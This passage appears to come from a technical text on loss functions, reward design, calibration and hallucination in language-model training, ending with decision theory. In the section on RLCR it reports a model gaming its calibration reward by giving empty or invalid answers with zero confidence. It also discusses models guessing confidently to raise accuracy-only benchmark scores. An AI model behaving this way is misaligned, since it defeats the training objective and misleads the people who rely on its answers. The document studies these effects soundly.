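
Davis and Recht showed that several popular training methods for verifiable rewards maximise an increasing function of the model's probability of answering a question correctly, averaged over the questions. The methods differ in how they weight the sampled answers.

- REINFORCE weights each answer by its reward and averages over all the samples. It maximises t.
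- A form of rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and averages over the correct ones only. It maximises a function close to log t, and gets closer as the number of samples grows. If the program instead keeps sampling until it has a chosen number of correct answers, it maximises log t exactly.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, subtracts the average reward of the samples and divides by their standard deviation. It maximises a function close to arcsin √t.

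Engineers usually justify such weights as ways of reducing noise. Davis and Recht's result is that the weights also change the objective. The effect is easiest to see in the factor by which each method multiplies the gradient of t:

| Objective | t = 0.01 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t (REINFORCE) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, 16 samples | 14.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| log t | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
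| 2 arcsin √t (idealised GRPO) | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 |

Rejection sampling with 16 samples gives a hard question about 15 times the weight that REINFORCE does, rather than 100 times, because most batches of 16 contain no correct answer. GRPO also gives hard questions more weight than moderately difficult ones, but it gives just as much weight to questions that the model almost always gets right.

The choice of function does not change which model is best in two cases. The first is training on a single question, since any increasing function of t is highest where t is highest. The second is training a model flexible enough to answer every question correctly with certainty, since t = 1 on every question maximises all of these functions. Davis and Recht compare the debate over GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between log loss and hinge loss for a classifier, and see no reason to prefer any other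 function to t itself.

The choice matters when the model can't do well on every question at once. In the previous section's maximum-likelihood example, it rained on three days out of four and log loss favoured a constant probability of q = 0.75. A forecast sampled from the same model has an expected reward of 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. Idealised GRPO also ends at q = 1. Its weights at q and 1 − q are equal, so each rainy day raises q as much as each dry day lowers it, and q rises because there are more rainy days.

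It also matters when training stops long before the best model, as it usually does. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method, MaxRL, that averages over correct answers only, like rejection sampling, and adds a baseline. The argument for it starts from the series

log t = −[(1 − t) + (1 − t)²/2 + (1 − t)³/3 + …]

Here (1 − t)ᵏ is the probability that k independent tries all fail. Keeping only the first term gives t − 1, which is the ordinary expected reward minus a constant. Each additional sample lets MaxRL include another term, which brings its objective closer to log t, whereas in REINFORCE additional samples only reduce the noise.

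In the ImageNet test, MaxRL came close to training with log loss once it had enough samples. In another test, where small models learned to find paths through mazes, MaxRL did better with 4 samples per maze than RLOO (a variant of REINFORCE with a baseline) did with 128. For two language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four mathematics benchmarks. These results suggest that the course of training matters a good deal in practice. They don't contradict Davis and Recht, whose claim is about the best possible model and who allow that the function may affect the course of training.

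Davis and Recht's doubts about the theoretical case for log t are harder to dismiss. Maximum likelihood applies to observed data, but when a question has many correct outputs, no particular one was observed, and t is their combined probability. Maximizing log t then resembles classification with several correct labels, and the usual statistical arguments for log loss don't automatically apply.

### Supervised fine-tuning seen as reinforcement learning

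Supervised fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained language model on example answers, normally with log loss. Several papers argue that it is a special case of reinforcement learning. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive the connection by asking which reward would give the same gradient. Let y* be the reference answer, and let the reward be 1/π(y*|x) for that answer and 0 for every other. The policy gradient is then

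π(y*|x) × [1/π(y*|x)] × ∇log π(y*|x) = ∇log π(y*|x)

which is exactly the update of supervised fine-tuning. The algebra is right, but this reward is unusual because it changes whenever the model does. It is 100 when the model gives the reference answer a probability of 0.01, and falls to 2 once the probability reaches 0.5. Its expected value is π × 1/π = 1 for every model, so as an ordinary objective it would leave nothing to improve. The equivalence holds only if the program recalculates the reward at each step and treats it as a constant while taking the gradient.

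No fixed reward can replace log loss. The expected value of a fixed reward is a weighted sum of the model's probabilities, so it is linear in them. It is highest when all the probability is on the output with the highest average reward, or it is flat between outputs that tie. Expected log loss is curved, and in the rain example it is lowest only at q = 0.75. Log loss can be written as a reward, log q(y), but this is a reward for the distribution the model reports, not a fixed reward for an answer it samples. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning therefore share a form of update but have different objectives. Wu and colleagues similarly describe the reinforcement-learning view as solely a theoretical lens.

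*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser connection, in which supervised fine-tuning maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. In the simplest case, there is one correct answer, and the expected reward is t, the probability the model assigns to that answer. Since t ≥ 1 + log t, the expected reward is at least 1 minus the log loss. A log loss of 0.1 therefore guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.9. But at t = 0.01 the bound is about −3.6, which is useless because the reward can't be negative.

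### Removing the inverse-probability weight

Wu and colleagues regard the 1/π reward as a flaw because it becomes very large whenever the model assigns the reference answer a low probability. They argue that this makes training unstable and leads models to memorise rare examples. Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies the log loss of each token by the model's current probability for that token. Since π ∇log π = ∇π, this amounts to maximising the probability of each token instead of its logarithm. That objective is the linear score described in the previous section, which is not proper.

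Researchers trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematical solutions and tested them on five benchmarks. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after dynamic fine-tuning. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 21.3%, 23.6% and 37.2%. In a separate test on factual questions, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.1%.

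The gains in mathematics are large, but they are weak evidence for the theory behind the method, because the derivation concerns the probability of the whole answer, while the program that produced the gains weights each token separately. When Wu and colleagues weighted by the probability of the whole answer, accuracy stayed at 15.8%, about where it began. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, and a weight that small stops training almost completely. A probability that small also means that a model will almost never reproduce a long reference answer word for word, so a practical reward has to accept any text that reaches the right result.

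*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It compares the two objectives on tasks where the model was strong, middling or weak before training, as measured by the average probability it gave to the tokens of the training answers.

| Task | Model | Average token probability before training | Score with log loss | Score with the linear objective |
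|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medical questions | LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles with letters drawn in text characters | Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The scores are percentages correct, and the probabilities for medicine and the puzzles are typical of the task, not of the model. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the size of the updates. If p is the probability of the reference token, the slope with respect to that token's raw score (its logit) is proportional to 1 − p under log loss and to p(1 − p) under the linear objective. At p = 0.01, the linear objective's slope is 100 times smaller. This smaller slope helps when the model is already competent and an improbable token is likely to be noise or a matter of style, but it prevents learning when nearly every correct token is improbable.

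In a further test that supports this account, Li and colleagues kept log loss but skipped every token to which the model gave a probability below 0.2. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy rose from 17.0% to 32.0%, almost matching the linear objective's 32.8%. Most of the benefit can thus come from ignoring improbable tokens, without making the gradient resemble a policy gradient.

Other groups found smaller or less reliable gains. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions. Its average accuracy was 31.4% before training, 33.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 29.2% after dynamic fine-tuning. They attribute the drop to a feedback loop in which the model concentrates on answers to which it already assigns high probability and drifts away from its starting point. Adding a penalty for that drift raised accuracy to 42.0%. With 100,000 questions, dynamic fine-tuning did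 better than ordinary fine-tuning even without the penalty. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, derive the same 1/π weight as Wu and colleagues. When they tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a general set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 64.4% after dynamic fine-tuning and 60.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Wen and colleagues use the same analogy but arrive at a nearly opposite weighting. They sample two answers to each question, estimate the model's success rate, and multiply the supervised loss by 1 minus that rate, which is the advantage a correct answer would have in reinforcement learning. Questions the model already gets right therefore receive little weight, and questions it always fails receive full weight. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 57.4% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 52.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 56.4% with no fine-tuning.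 For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of fine-tuning tied at 24.2%. Both methods could help, since Wen and colleagues weight whole questions while Wu and colleagues weight tokens, but a developer can't choose between them from the analogy alone.

### A reward that trains probabilities

A reward of 1 or 0 for a sampled answer pushes a model towards certainty, but a different reward can train honest probabilities. Let a model give probability q_a to each option a, sample one option, and receive

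R = c_a − q_a

where c_a is 1 if the sampled option is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This reward is correctness minus stated probability. A correct answer earns less if the model was already confident in it, and a wrong answer costs more. If the program treats R as a plain number and takes no gradient through it, the policy gradient is

Σ q_a (c_a − q_a) ∇log q_a = Σ (c_a − q_a) ∇q_a = −½ ∇ Σ (q_a − c_a)²

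The first step uses q ∇log q = ∇q, and the second uses the derivative of a square. The final sum is the Brier score over all the options, so the average update is half the negative gradient of the Brier score. With two options, the sum includes the same error twice, so it is twice the yes-or-no Brier score of the previous section. Antunes and colleagues give this derivation and credit the observation to Anthony Maio, the developer of a small open model trained with this reward.

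The instruction to take no gradient through R is essential. Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.7 and a training program maximised the expected value of R directly, letting R vary with the model. The expected value is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)²

which is highest at q = 0.6, not at 0.7. The honest report comes from the update rule. It is not the report that earns the highest average reward. As with the 1/π reward, R depends on the model's own probability, so it is not a fixed reward for an answer, and the argument about linear objectives doesn't apply to it.

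When the labels are known, the reward has no obvious advantage over the Brier score, which leads to the same optimum without sampling noise. Antunes and colleagues think the reward is the right choice when the only evidence is the outcome of the action taken, as with the misdirected court letter.

### Loss and reward on the same model

*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) compares the two kinds of training on one model. The model, also called SanSi, is a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, adapted to choose among listed options and return a probability for each. It passes its input through the same layers eight times and gives a set of probabilities after every pass.

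The supervised version trained for 1,000 steps on the sum of log loss and the Brier score. The reward version used the same examples, settings and random seeds, and its first 200 steps were identical. From step 201, it sampled 32 answers after each pass, scored each one by correctness minus stated probability, and subtracted the average reward of the 32. Because that average includes the sampled answer, the expected gradient is harmlessly multiplied by 31/32. GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation, but the program did not. With two options, that division would erase the information about how far the stated probability was from the outcome.

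The test set had 10,027 questions, and the figures are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Measure after the eighth pass | Supervised loss | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| Calibration error | 0.093 | 0.076 |
| Unanswerable questions given a confident answer | 17.5% | 21.6% |

The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (95% interval −0.7 to 0.1 points). Calibration error is the average gap, across ten bands of confidence, between the model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. It was lower with the reward for all three seeds, but the model trained on the reward was more often confident when a question lacked the evidence needed to answer it.

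The better calibration may be due to the scoring rule rather than the use of a reward. The supervised loss contained log loss as well as the Brier score, while the reward follows the gradient of the Brier score alone. Gan and colleagues also trained a third version of SanSi on log loss alone, which had a calibration error of 0.104 and an accuracy of 71.6%. Calibration error thus fell as the Brier score's part in training grew, as expected if the scoring rule made the difference. A supervised run on the Brier score alone would separate the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

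The conditions also favoured training on the reward. The first fifth of training, 200 steps, was supervised, so the model was unlikely to begin learning from its own attempts with the near-zero success rates that made REINFORCE fail on ImageNet. And when a question has only a few options, 32 samples will usually include most of the plausible ones, so their rewards provide much of the information that a label would have given.

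## When rewarding accuracy and penalising error lead to different behaviour

Suppose students must answer every question in a quiz. Giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is then equivalent to giving 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second scheme lowers every student's total by 1 point per question, so it doesn't change the students' ranking or the best strategy, which is to give the most probable answer.

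Rewarding accuracy and penalising error are no longer equivalent once students may write "I don't know" for a score of 0. Let p be the probability that a student's best answer is right.

| Scheme | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | p |
| Penalty for error | 0 | 0 | −1 | p − 1 |

With the reward for accuracy, answering scores p on average, where p is the student's probability of being right. This is never below the 0 scored by abstaining, so a student with any chance of being right should guess. With the penalty for error, answering scores p − 1 on average, which is never above 0, so even a student who is 99% sure should leave the question blank.

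As the first section explained, adding a constant to a score is harmless if the constant doesn't depend on the output. The penalty scheme doesn't meet this condition, because it lowers the scores for right and wrong answers by 1 but leaves "I don't know" at 0. If the examiner also lowered "I don't know" to −1, students would again do best by answering everything. Behaviour depends on the differences between the scores of all the available outputs, not on whether people call those scores rewards or penalties.

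For any three scores with "I don't know" between wrong and right, answering pays when

p > (score for "I don't know" − score for wrong) / (score for right − score for wrong)

If a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0.5 and a wrong answer scores 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being right is above 0.5. The threshold is the same with scores of 1, 0 and −1, which are the first three scores doubled and then lowered by 1. An examiner can therefore discourage guessing equally well by giving half a point for a blank or by deducting a point for an error.

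### Choosing the confidence threshold

An examiner can also choose a threshold, t, and work out the penalty from it. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k, the expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is p − (1 − p)k. Setting k = t/(1 − t) makes this score zero at p = t, positive above it and negative below it.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for an answer with an 80% chance of being right |
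|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 |

A threshold of 0.2 suits multiple-choice questions with five options, since a blind guess then gains nothing on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, list several national exams that use or have used such penalties, including India's JEE and NEET and earlier versions of the American SAT. They propose the same formula for testing language models. (They give the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

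### Accuracy-only grading and hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model, such as an invented birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations begin in pretraining and persist because most benchmarks score models using the reward for accuracy in the table above.

The pretraining half of the argument follows from log loss. Suppose a model has learned that certain kinds of text state people's birthdays, but has never seen a particular person's birthday. To minimise its expected log loss, it should spread its probability over all the dates. Those probabilities are calibrated, but a date sampled from them will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The model will write "I don't know" only about as often as the phrase appears in its training text.

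Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result by using the language model as a classifier, which counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They test this classifier on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. The model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate if the model is roughly calibrated and there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For facts with no pattern, the bound depends on how many appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

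Later training could teach the model to abstain, but this would lower its score on an accuracy-only benchmark. If two models are identical except that one guesses whenever the other says "I don't know", the one that guesses will have the higher expected score, even if its guesses are rarely right. A guess with probability p of being correct adds p points to the expected score, so guessing an unknown birthday adds 1/365 of a point, and choosing between two equally plausible names adds half a point. The incentive to guess is therefore strongest on questions where the model has partial knowledge.

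Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that were prominent on leaderboards in 2025. Nine marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult questions from many fields). The exception was WildBench, which grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. A reply of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

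OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Share right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | 24% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would score −51 per 100 questions to gpt-5-thinking-mini's −4. In fact any penalty above about 0.04, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of only 4%, reverses the ranking. (This rescoring takes the answers as they were. A model that knew about the penalty might have abstained more often.)

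Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to penalise errors and to state the threshold in the instructions for each question. They think adding a few separate hallucination tests would achieve little while the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing. Stating the threshold also makes comparisons fairer. If the penalty is hidden, a high one favours models that abstain often and a low one favours models that rarely do. If the penalty is known, a model does best at any threshold t by answering when its chance of being right exceeds t.

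### How far the argument goes

The survey shows that the incentive exists, but not how much hallucination it causes. A benchmark score doesn't change a model's parameters. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations influence hallucination indirectly, through developers, who build models to do well on them. The link is more direct in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the right-or-wrong grade is itself the reward.

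Another objection is that hallucination is unavoidable. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give several impossibility proofs. One concerns the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve in general. They conclude that any model that answers "yes" or "no" to every such question must be wrong infinitely often. OpenAI replies that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. The two positions are compatible because the proof covers only models that must answer "yes" or "no". Mohsin and colleagues themselves say that one source of hallucination is grading that treats uncertainty as error.

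Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, objects on commercial grounds. In an essay quoted in Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, Xing argues that users would soon abandon a chatbot that admitted ignorance even 30% of the time, and that estimating uncertainty could make models much more expensive to run. OpenAI disputes the second point, saying that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. But if Xing is right about users, companies would still have a commercial incentive to favour confident answers, however benchmarks changed.

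Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are too few categories. Some errors are worse than others, a biography may contain one false sentence among fifty, and a good reply to a vague question may be a clarifying question. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a vague one with its subject removed. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

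The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. They got 52.0% of those answers wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete versions. About three-quarters of all wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might", and wrong answers to incomplete questions were not significantly more likely to be hedged than other wrong answers. Accuracy-only grading would encourage this behaviour, but the study didn't test what caused it.

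Graders can easily penalise caution by accident, as happened in that study. Two human raters agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both checked for correctness, but both had marked requests for clarification as wrong, against the study's rules. Sadi and colleagues had to relabel 247 replies. They cite a version of Kalai and colleagues' argument published in *Nature* in 2026, and still recommend that evaluations count clarification as a separate outcome that can earn credit. This suggests the practice was not yet standard.

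### Rewarding honest confidence

A penalty with a threshold requires someone to choose t in advance. The alternative is to have the model give both an answer and its confidence, and let the reader decide whether that confidence is high enough. Damani and colleagues call their method for training this RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states, the reward is

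R = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score of the stated confidence. With a confidence of 0.6, the reward is 0.84 for a right answer and -0.36 for a wrong one. With a confidence of 1, the rewards are 1 and -1.

It isn't obvious that this reward favours good answers, since a model could also reduce the Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. To check, let p be the probability that an answer is right. The expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as in the section on common losses, so the expected reward is

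p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With honest reports, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberate error earns 0. Claiming certainty in the 60% answer would reduce its expected reward to 0.20.

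RLCR is closely related to the threshold penalty. Multiply that scheme's scores by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. This leaves the threshold where it was. Now suppose that the model answers at every threshold below its stated confidence q and abstains at every threshold above it. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

∫₀^q (c − t) dt = cq − q²/2

which is exactly half the RLCR reward. RLCR thus amounts to grading each answer at every threshold at once, with equal weight on each.

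### What RLCR did to accuracy and calibration

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both of the relevant paragraphs, a third had one and a third had none, so the model could not always work out the answer. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence between 0 and 1. For comparison, they trained the same model with a plain reward of 1 or 0 for correctness and asked for its confidence only at test time. They trained both versions using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation.

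They tested the models on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present, and on six datasets that played no part in training.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Average accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Plain reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Plain reward, with a separate model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
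| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The difference in HotpotQA accuracy is well within the margin of error, which is about 3 points for each model, but the difference in calibration is large. The plain-reward model nearly always stated a confidence between 90% and 100%, whether it was right or not. Its calibration error of 0.37 is what a model with 63% accuracy would get by stating 100% confidence every time.

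A model that is right 62% of the time could achieve a low calibration error by giving 62% confidence to every answer, so a low error alone would not prove that RLCR's confidence was informative. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The figure was 69% for RLCR and 50% for the plain reward, which is no better than chance.

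The plain-reward model was not trained to state its confidence, so the fairer comparison is with the version whose confidence came from a separate model that Damani and colleagues trained for that purpose. RLCR is only slightly better calibrated than that version, although it needs one model instead of two. The results also only modestly support the idea that the plain reward causes overconfidence. The model was already badly overconfident before training, and the plain reward raised its calibration error on the six other datasets only from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA the error fell, because accuracy rose while confidence stayed high.

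The average for the six datasets hides large differences between them.

| Dataset | Accuracy, plain reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, plain reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.4% | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 62.2% | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 39.5% | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
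| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 38.6% | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

RLCR was worse calibrated than the plain reward on CommonsenseQA, where the plain-reward model's constant near-certainty happened to be close to its 91% accuracy. On SimpleQA, RLCR's calibration error of 0.34 was far below the plain reward's but still large.

Damani and colleagues also trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. On three mathematics tests, the plain reward gave 72.9% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.26, while RLCR gave 72.7% and 0.10. A separate confidence model also achieved a calibration error of 0.10. On five datasets from other subjects, RLCR was slightly less accurate than the plain reward (50.9% against 52.5%) but had a much lower calibration error (0.25 against 0.49).

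In another version of RLCR, the model was first trained on 500 written examples of how to analyse its uncertainty. This gave the lowest calibration error in mathematics, 0.08, but accuracy in other subjects dropped to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. A prompt instruction not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

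The HotpotQA result held for two other models. RLCR lowered calibration error from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B. Accuracy fell by less than 1 point in both cases.

RLCR changes both the reward and what the model writes, so either could explain the improvement in calibration. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its analysis of uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Having the plain-reward model write such an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on RLCR's reward.

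They also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold for answering at a 0.5 chance of being right. When told at test time to answer every question and state its confidence, the model trained this way was 62.1% accurate and had a calibration error of 0.31. With a single threshold, a model learns only whether its chance of being right is above or below one half. Damani and colleagues add that rewarding abstention can stop a model from attempting hard questions, and so from learning to solve them.

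### Why log loss fails in the same role

Log loss is also a strictly proper scoring rule, so it might seem an equally good choice for the confidence term. The reward would be c minus the log loss of the stated confidence. For an honest model, its expected value is

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward with the Brier score | Expected reward with log loss |
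|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

An answer that is sure to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of 0, earns a reward of 0. With log loss, this is more than the expected reward for an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Stating confidence honestly still maximises the expected reward for any given answer, but on hard questions the model earns more by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong.

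This happens when the confidence term is too large relative to the reward for being right. Damani and colleagues prove that, with a reward of w for a right answer, answers more likely to be right always get a higher expected reward only if w is at least the loss for a right answer minus the loss for a wrong one, at every stated confidence q. For the Brier score, this difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so w = 1 is the smallest value that works. With w = 0.5, an answer certain to be wrong would score better than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. For log loss, the difference is log((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0, so a larger w reduces the problem but never removes it. At w = 5, an answer certain to be wrong still scores better than answers with less than about a 2% chance of being right.

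Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities, and had to predict the next draw and state its confidence. The prompt also allowed it to give the invalid answer −1 with a confidence of 0. The model trained with the Brier score predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had a calibration error of 0.02. The model trained with log loss gave the invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy and calibration error were both 0.

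On HotpotQA, however, log loss did not produce this collapse. Accuracy was 59.5% and calibration error was 0.07, both slightly worse than with the Brier score. Damani and colleagues think the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. The prompts may matter too, because a flaw in the reward affects training only if the model samples outputs that exploit it. The toy task's prompt explicitly offered the invalid answer, whereas on HotpotQA the model would have had to discover the strategy itself.

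Removing the reward for correctness caused a collapse on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues took the model they had trained with the plain reward and continued training it on the Brier score alone. It began to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell from 63.0% to 0, with a calibration error of 0. Kalai and colleagues had warned of this possibility, arguing that calibration error does not measure hallucination because a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of 0. The model did not collapse when Damani and colleagues applied the Brier reward only to the text after the answer, so that training no longer changed the answer directly. Its accuracy was then 62.0% and its calibration error 0.08.

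## Loss as negative utility in decision theory

A penalty of 3 for a wrong answer and a reward of 1 for a right one imply a judgement that one error does as much harm as three right answers do good. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, makes such judgements explicit. A utility measures how good an outcome is for someone, and a loss is a utility with the sign reversed. Reversing the sign causes no problems, but most loss functions also omit something that a utility would include, which matters once predictions affect the world.

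### From measurement errors to decisions

The idea grew out of the study of measurement errors. In 1774, Pierre-Simon Laplace looked for the best single estimate of when an event occurred, given observations that disagreed. He showed that the median of the possible times has the smallest expected absolute error. *Gauss on least-squares and maximum-likelihood estimation* (Magnus, 2021) describes two ways that Carl Friedrich Gauss arrived at squared error. In 1809, Gauss argued from probability, using maximum likelihood for normally distributed errors. In 1823, he dropped the normal distribution and judged estimates by the size of their errors, looking for the one with the smallest variance among those that are linear in the observations and right on average.

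The economist Francis Edgeworth stated the principle in words in 1887. The textbook chapter *Decision functions* quotes a passage in which he credited Gauss and Laplace with seeking the value that was most advantageous given "the frequency and the seriousness of the error", rather than the one most probably right.

Abraham Wald turned this principle into a general theory. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces the theory to a 1939 paper in which Wald gave each possible error a weight, often an amount of money. Wald held that neither mathematics nor statistics could determine those weights. In 1943, a US Navy captain complained that tests of naval shells continued long after an experienced officer could have seen which firing method was better. Wald responded with a test that could stop after any observation, depending on the results so far. By 1950, his theory added the expected cost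 of gathering data to the expected loss from the final decision. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) also considered the weights now called 0–1 loss.

Leonard Savage, who had worked in the same wartime research group, reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and explained the theory with the problem of whether to carry an umbrella. It has four parts:

- the state, s, is the unknown fact that matters, such as whether it will rain
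- the action, a, is what the decision maker does, such as taking the umbrella
- the loss, L(s, a), is how bad that action is in that state
- the decision rule, δ, maps each possible observation x to an action, such as "take the umbrella if the sky is dark"

A supervised model is a decision rule in this sense. Its input is the observation, its prediction is the action, and the label is the state.

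### When a number counts as a utility

An expected loss is an average, so it depends on the sizes of the losses as well as their order. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such an average can represent someone's preferences, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944. Their theorem concerns gambles, which give each of several outcomes a known probability. It requires a person's preferences to satisfy four axioms:

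- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A, whatever C is and whatever the probabilities.

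If the axioms hold, there is a function U of the outcomes such that the person prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected U.

The proof also provides a way to measure U. We can assign the best outcome a utility of 100 and the worst a utility of 0. If the person is indifferent between outcome B and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, then B has a utility of 70. Independence lets us replace every outcome in a complicated gamble with its equivalent gamble between best and worst. This leaves a single gamble between the two, in which the chance of the best outcome is the expected utility divided by 100.

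The choice of 100 and 0 was arbitrary, so U is unique only up to a positive rescaling and a shift. If V = aU + b with a > 0, the expected value of V is a times the expected value of U, plus b, so both functions rank all gambles identically. Every utility function that represents the same preferences has this form, because it must place B 70% of the way from the worst outcome to the best. It is therefore meaningless to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, but ratios of utility differences are meaningful.

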